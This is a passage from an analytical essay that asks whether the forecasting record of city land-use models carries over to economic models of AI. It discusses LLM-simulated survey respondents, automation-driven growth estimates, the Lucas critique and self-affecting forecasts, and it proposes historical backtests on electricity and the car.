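The gap is wider for families, trust and politics. *Automation and Aging* includes fertility, and Abrahams and Levy reason about politics from what happened after the factories closed, but neither offers a tested prediction of how AI will change births or votes. To extend the insurance town example to its next election, a modeller would have to invent an equation linking layoffs to votes or find another way to represent voters.

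### Simulated people

A simulation can use a language model instead of equations to decide what each person does. The program gives the model a description of the person, such as their age, job and savings, along with current prices and wages. It then adds up everyone's decisions, updates the prices and repeats the process. The simulated people could in principle respond to anything that words can describe, including a rumour or an election.

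*SimCity* (2025) applies this idea to a city. When its developers changed the price of electricity, prices drifted back to their earlier level, as expected from textbook economics. When they changed production halfway through a run so that it needed only IT skills, the income gap between workers with IT skills and those with physical skills widened. The second result adds little because it follows almost directly from the change.

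In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer a long-running social survey as each person would. The simulated people reproduced the real answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. In five behavioural experiments, the participants and their simulated versions showed the same four effects.

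This is good evidence that an interview and a language model together can predict what people think under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence about how the same people would react to losing their occupation, because nobody in the comparison had gone through that. The comparison also tested people one at a time, while most second-order effects arise when people respond to each other.

Errors may also fail to cancel out. When real people misjudge how they would cope with losing their jobs, some are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. But simulated people who all run on the same language model share its misjudgements, so adding more of them would make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

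A historical test is difficult too. Text from 2024 shows that people kept working from home after the lockdowns, so using a language model trained on it to simulate workers' choices in a 2019 city repeats the mistake of calibrating a model on the year it is supposed to predict. A clean test needs an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Researchers could, for example, simulate next year's school leavers now, publish the predicted number who will choose computer science, and compare it with the Clearinghouse's count in October 2027.

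## Does the record of city models carry over to AI?

City modellers have made mistakes over decades of forecasting. Whether AI modellers are likely to make similar ones depends on how alike the two forecasting problems are.

### What each model has to work out

A LUTI model takes the region's totals and any new technology as inputs, so it mainly has to predict where everyone goes. Models of AI and growth have to predict both the technology and the totals, which in *GATE* depend on each other.

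*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950.

Their forecast depends on how much faster machines improve than people. The gap has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year in American business as a whole and 9.5 in the computer industry. Past data can't show which pattern AI will follow. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows the pattern of business as a whole, but approaches 10% by 2040 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

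The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If firms automated at half the rate the tool reported, the minimum gap for business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Forecasts of the total therefore differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects growth scenarios from other studies. The most cautious, from Acemoglu, adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. The most extreme has the economy growing by 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, Acemoglu's figure would make the economy 23% larger after ten years, while growth of 30% a year would make it nearly 14 times as large. Sacramento's planners, by comparison, misjudged their region's growth in households by about 0.9 percentage points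 a year.

| | City models | Models of AI and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases to learn from | Many cities, with regular censuses and many new roads and railways | A few technologies, such as electricity and computers, each of which arrived once |
| Pace of change | Slow. Over 98% of the land that was residential in Europe in 1990 still was in 2015 | Disputed, from an extra 0.12% a year to growth of 30% a year |
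| What is exogenous | Regional population and jobs, technology, most planning decisions | In GATE, the set of tasks, the computing power needed to automate them, and productivity outside AI |
| How far parameters hold | In Toronto over 20 years, sensitivity to travel time changed by 9% to 20%, and sensitivity to cost by 36% to 161% | Unknown. Jones and Tonetti get very different futures from two sectors of the same economy |
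| How soon errors show | At the next census, for where people live. The effect of a single road never shows directly | Within a few years for a boom in growth. After about 75 years for whether some tasks will always need people |

The 75 years come from three versions of Jones and Tonetti's forecast for business as a whole. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people and growth ends up at about 0.5% a year. The third falls in between. Incomes follow nearly the same path in all three until about 2100, so a modeller couldn't tell from the coming decades' data which version was right.

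### The pessimistic argument

Someone who distrusts models of AI could argue as follows.

1. City models often failed to predict modest changes that censuses measured well.
2. AI's effects will be larger, and the data on them are worse.
3. Models do worse when changes are larger and data are worse.
4. So models of AI's effects deserve less trust than city models.

The claim about city models is largely right for small areas, with exceptions such as the forecast of how people in Toronto would commute. But in nearly all the tests, the models had the correct totals as inputs, and the few models that calculated a total themselves did worse.

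The data on AI are poor, and a modeller can't calibrate an equation to an effect that most firms haven't noticed yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which together imply about 0.6% fewer workers.

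However, the claim that AI's effects will be large is itself a forecast, and someone who rejects every model of AI has little basis for making it. If the effects are as small as Acemoglu expects, a model that predicted small effects will have small errors.

Models may do worse when changes are larger, but the no-change forecast also does worse. Suppose a town's employment grows by 5% and a model predicts a fall of 2%. The model misses by 7 points and the no-change forecast by 5, so the town would have done better without the model. If AI instead cuts the town's employment by 40% and the model predicts a cut of 20%, the model's error nearly triples to 20 points, but the no-change forecast misses by 40.

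A model with large errors can therefore be worth having if it gets the direction and rough size right. A large change doesn't guarantee that it will. Mexico's trade grew enormously after NAFTA, but one prominent model was no better than chance at picking the industries where it grew. For AI's effect on wages, even the direction depends on a parameter that economists can only estimate from older technologies. The argument is good reason to expect large errors, but not to conclude that people would forecast better without the models.

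### When the rules change

Another reason for pessimism is that people may stop behaving as they did when the modeller collected the data. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, gives the best-known version of this argument. Lucas argued that the equations in a model of the economy describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. When the government changes its policy, expectations change and so do decisions. Equations fitted under the old policy then give wrong answers about the new one.

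His most famous example was the idea that a country could have permanently higher output if it accepted higher inflation. In a simplified version of his equation,

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

because firms can mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products. Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2% for twenty years, so everyone expects 2%. A modeller without data on expectations will find that each extra point of inflation goes with 0.5% more output. The model will then predict that inflation of 5% raises output by 1.5% for good. Output does rise at first, but people come to expect 5% and the gain disappears.

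The model could still forecast the next few months very well. Lucas thought the large models of the time did, partly because their users kept adjusting the constants to match the latest errors, much as transport modellers use K-factors. He argued that this success was no evidence that the models could compare policies.

Modellers of AI policy will have many chances to make the same mistake. Lucas noted that people facing a temporary tax rise keep up much of their spending because they expect their income to recover. By the same logic, a laid-off claims handler would probably save much of a one-off payment but spend most of a guaranteed income for life. A model that took its spending equation from a study of one-off payments would therefore understate how much a guaranteed income would raise demand.

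Structural models partly answer the objection, because a modeller who represents how people make plans can recalculate those plans under a new policy. But Lucas noted in a footnote that changes in technology also make parameters drift, probably as a *random walk*, in which each year's value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step. A parameter that typically moves by 2% in a year would typically be about 10% from where it started after 25 years, in an unpredictable direction. A city modeller might accept this drift as background noise, but a modeller of AI is trying to predict the change in technology itself.

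How much behaviour shifts when policy changes is an empirical question. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that Lucas's opponents tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, and explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s in other ways. One opponent, Lawrence Klein, wanted economists to study how people actually form expectations. The paper adds that some official bodies, including the French Treasury, still used models open to the critique. The Toronto surveys suggest that the size of the shift varies by parameter.

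Lucas also thought that people's responses to a change of rules may be predictable from past data if the government announces the change and people understand it. A tax on AI services that rises on a published schedule would be easier to model than a series of emergency measures.

Spiekermann and Wegener make a similar point about shocks when they warn that preferences estimated in good times may mislead in bad ones. They also think that markets will seldom be in equilibrium after big changes, which is a problem for models of AI because GATE and most of the others calculate an optimum or an equilibrium. Constraints may be a better guide than preferences, since a clerk with two months' savings will take any available job, even if surveys show that clerks prefer other work.

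The switch to home working only partly supports this. The lockdowns explained where people worked during the lockdowns themselves, but knowing about them did not help predict that many people would keep working at home afterwards.

### Forecasts that people act on

Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast can affect what it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made reliable public forecasts impossible (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's effect.

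Suppose that 40% of next year's computing graduates would fail to find work in their field if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast makes some students switch subjects, so that

actual failure rate = 40% − 0.6 × forecast

A forecaster who ignores how readers will react to the forecast will publish 40%, and the actual rate will be 16%, whereas one who allows for their reaction will publish 25% and be correct. Simon argued that a forecast that remains correct after publication exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 100%, the line must then cross the diagonal where the two are equal.

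The forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, though, and the reaction has to change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a government promises to rescue an industry if the official forecast of job losses is above 10%. Losses will be 4% with a rescue and 15% without one. No forecast can then come true, because any forecast above 10% leads to losses of 4% and any other forecast leads to losses of 15%.

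*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows, without requiring smooth reactions, how to find predictors that influence events and still pass demanding tests of calibration. Calibration here means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But a predictor can pass these tests and still have the largest possible error. For example, if a forecaster gave everything a 50% chance, and this turned everything into a coin toss, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate *learning*, or predicting the world as it is, from *steering* it toward the forecast. An AI company that predicts rapid automation may attract the investment that brings it about.

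Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI has pushed unemployment to 10.2%. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reported that the account unsettled markets, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market fall may have been the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction".

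The post can't explain most of the fall in software shares, which had been dropping since October. It is also unclear whether such a scare makes the forecast more or less likely to come true. Lower share prices could make data centres harder to fund and so delay the layoffs, or managers could read the post and start cutting staff.

City forecasts change behaviour too, since a council may build a road to a district because a model predicts growth there. But few people read these forecasts and councils take years to act on them, while investors can respond to an AI forecast the same day.

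### How the replies hold up

Errors in individual zones matter less for national forecasts when they are unrelated, because they partly cancel out. If 100 equal districts each have an unrelated error of 10%, the error in their total is about 1%. But if every district is 10% too high because of the same wrong assumption, so is the total. National forecasts of AI depend on shared assumptions, such as how strong the bottlenecks are. And many questions people care about are local, such as whether a particular town will lose its largest employer.

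A better reply is that slow-moving buildings and institutions limit how far any forecast can go wrong. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP spent on those tasks, and σ measures how easily other tasks make up for one that is scarce. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 2% if σ is 0.5. They put tasks that people could do on a computer at a third of GDP. Automating all of those would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5 and by 238% if it is 0.75. GATE's default setting is equivalent to a σ of about 0.61, which gives 87%. The remaining tasks limit growth, but how much depends on σ, another parameter that nobody has measured for AI.

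Slow change also makes the no-change forecast more accurate, so it isn't an argument for using a model. And some things change quickly, as home working did from 2020, because most of the equipment was already in place. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

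Some modellers argue that people who reject formal models still use a model in their heads. Batty and Torrens think that untestable assumptions do harm mainly when they stay hidden. The wrong units in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* support this view, since readers could find the mistake only because the formula was written down, and they could not check a minister's hunch in the same way.

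But experts can quantify their judgement without building a model. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical outside medium-run forecasts. The economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance. Researchers can later score these forecasts against what happened, so a model of AI's effects has to be judged against them as well as against hunches.

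The remaining reply is that comparing policies needs less accuracy than predicting quantities. The city models give this some support, since those in the ISGLUTI study mostly agreed on the direction of a policy's effect, though not on its size. Lucas's argument contradicts it, because a policy that changes people's expectations can make the comparison the least reliable part of the forecast. Even if expectations stay the same, a subsidy for adopting AI could be the best or the worst of several policies for creating jobs, because in Huang's model the direction of the effect depends on the size of the savings.

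Engelberg's scenario discovery is a more careful use of the reply, because it doesn't assume that one ranking holds under all conditions.

### A test that AI modellers could run now

Simmonds proposes testing models of British cities against a ten-year historical record, with the parameters frozen at the starting date. Modellers of AI have no such record, but they could apply the same rule to an earlier technology. For example, they could start a model of the American economy in 1910, when many factories still ran on steam, use only evidence from before that date, and simulate the spread of electricity until 1940.

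There has been one attempt to check an AI model against earlier technologies, and it shows what to avoid. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* has a statistic that is positive if more automation raises a combined measure of household spending and low-skilled pay, and negative if it lowers it. The paper reports no wrong signs in five cases:

| Case | Value of the statistic | Where the value comes from |
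|---|---|---|
| British industrial revolution | 0 | Chosen because productivity rose but wages lagged |
| Electrification | +0.0764 | The same figure as in an invented scenario of broad gains |
| Computers | 0 | Chosen because the effects were mixed |
| Industrial robots | −0.0075 | Measured effects on wages and employment |
| Generative AI | −0.0036 | Assumed effects on workers, plus a measured share of gains to owners |

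The values for the industrial revolution, electricity and computers came from historians' verdicts, so the statistic was almost certain to match those verdicts. Nobody yet knows the right answer for generative AI. Robots are the best test case, but their figure leaves out the gains to owners of capital. Adding the 0.0164 that the paper uses for AI would make the robot figure positive, although the units don't strictly match. The paper describes the older cases as a sign check, not a full estimate.

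A proper test would run the model's equations from the starting year and score the size of the predicted changes. As in Rodier's study of Sacramento's traffic, it should include two runs, one with the actual fall in the price of electricity and one with the price that engineers expected in 1910. The difference would show how much of the error came from forecasting the technology, which city modellers seldom had to do.

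The period from 1910 to 1940 also includes a world war and the Depression, which no model of electricity would predict. Scoring should therefore focus on what electricity plausibly changed, such as which industries grew faster than others and where factories moved.

Modellers could also fit their equations to the history of electricity, freeze them, and then test them on the history of the car. The car is particularly useful because its largest second-order effects were on where people live, so modellers could test LUTI models on it too.

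There are few such technologies, and a model that guessed the direction of the main effect at random would get three out of three right one time in eight. Each technology can be scored on many industries and towns, but the model's errors across them are related, so a good result would still be modest evidence. Modellers also already know what effects the car had. To limit hindsight, a separate team could choose the technology and the outcomes after the modellers have frozen their equations.

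Jones and Tonetti's data could support a smaller test now. The share of income going to owners of capital was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. They fitted their model to all four figures. Fitting it to only the first three and forecasting 2023 would show whether it beats a no-change forecast, which misses by 9 percentage points. Their estimates of automation would need replacing first, though, because they came from ChatGPT, whose training data covers years after 2000.

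Each model should have to outperform simple forecasts. For a whole economy, these would be that growth continues at its recent rate and that every industry and region keeps its share of output. If a model can't predict the effects of electricity better than these forecasts, we have little reason to trust its predictions about AI.

Several teams should also run their models on the same scenario, such as AI cutting the cost of handling a customer's call by 80% over five years. Each team would report output, wages and jobs by region for 2030. The organisers would need to agree on the data first, since Batty and Torrens report that incompatible data and software left a comparison of city models inconclusive. If the results differ, the teams can trace the difference to an equation and look for evidence about it.

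Finally, the teams should publish dated forecasts with ranges, along with their code and inputs. Some could be settled soon, because growth passes 6% a year by 2030 in Jones and Tonetti's version based on the computer industry but stays close to 2% in the version based on business as a whole. Forecasts should also be conditional, for example predicting what happens to wages if computing power doubles every year, so that the rest can still be scored if a guess about investment is wrong.

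Publishing a forecast may change what happens, so the teams could also leave some forecasts sealed with a third party until the forecast date has passed. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts private. Nobody could react to them, so any error would come only from the model and its inputs.
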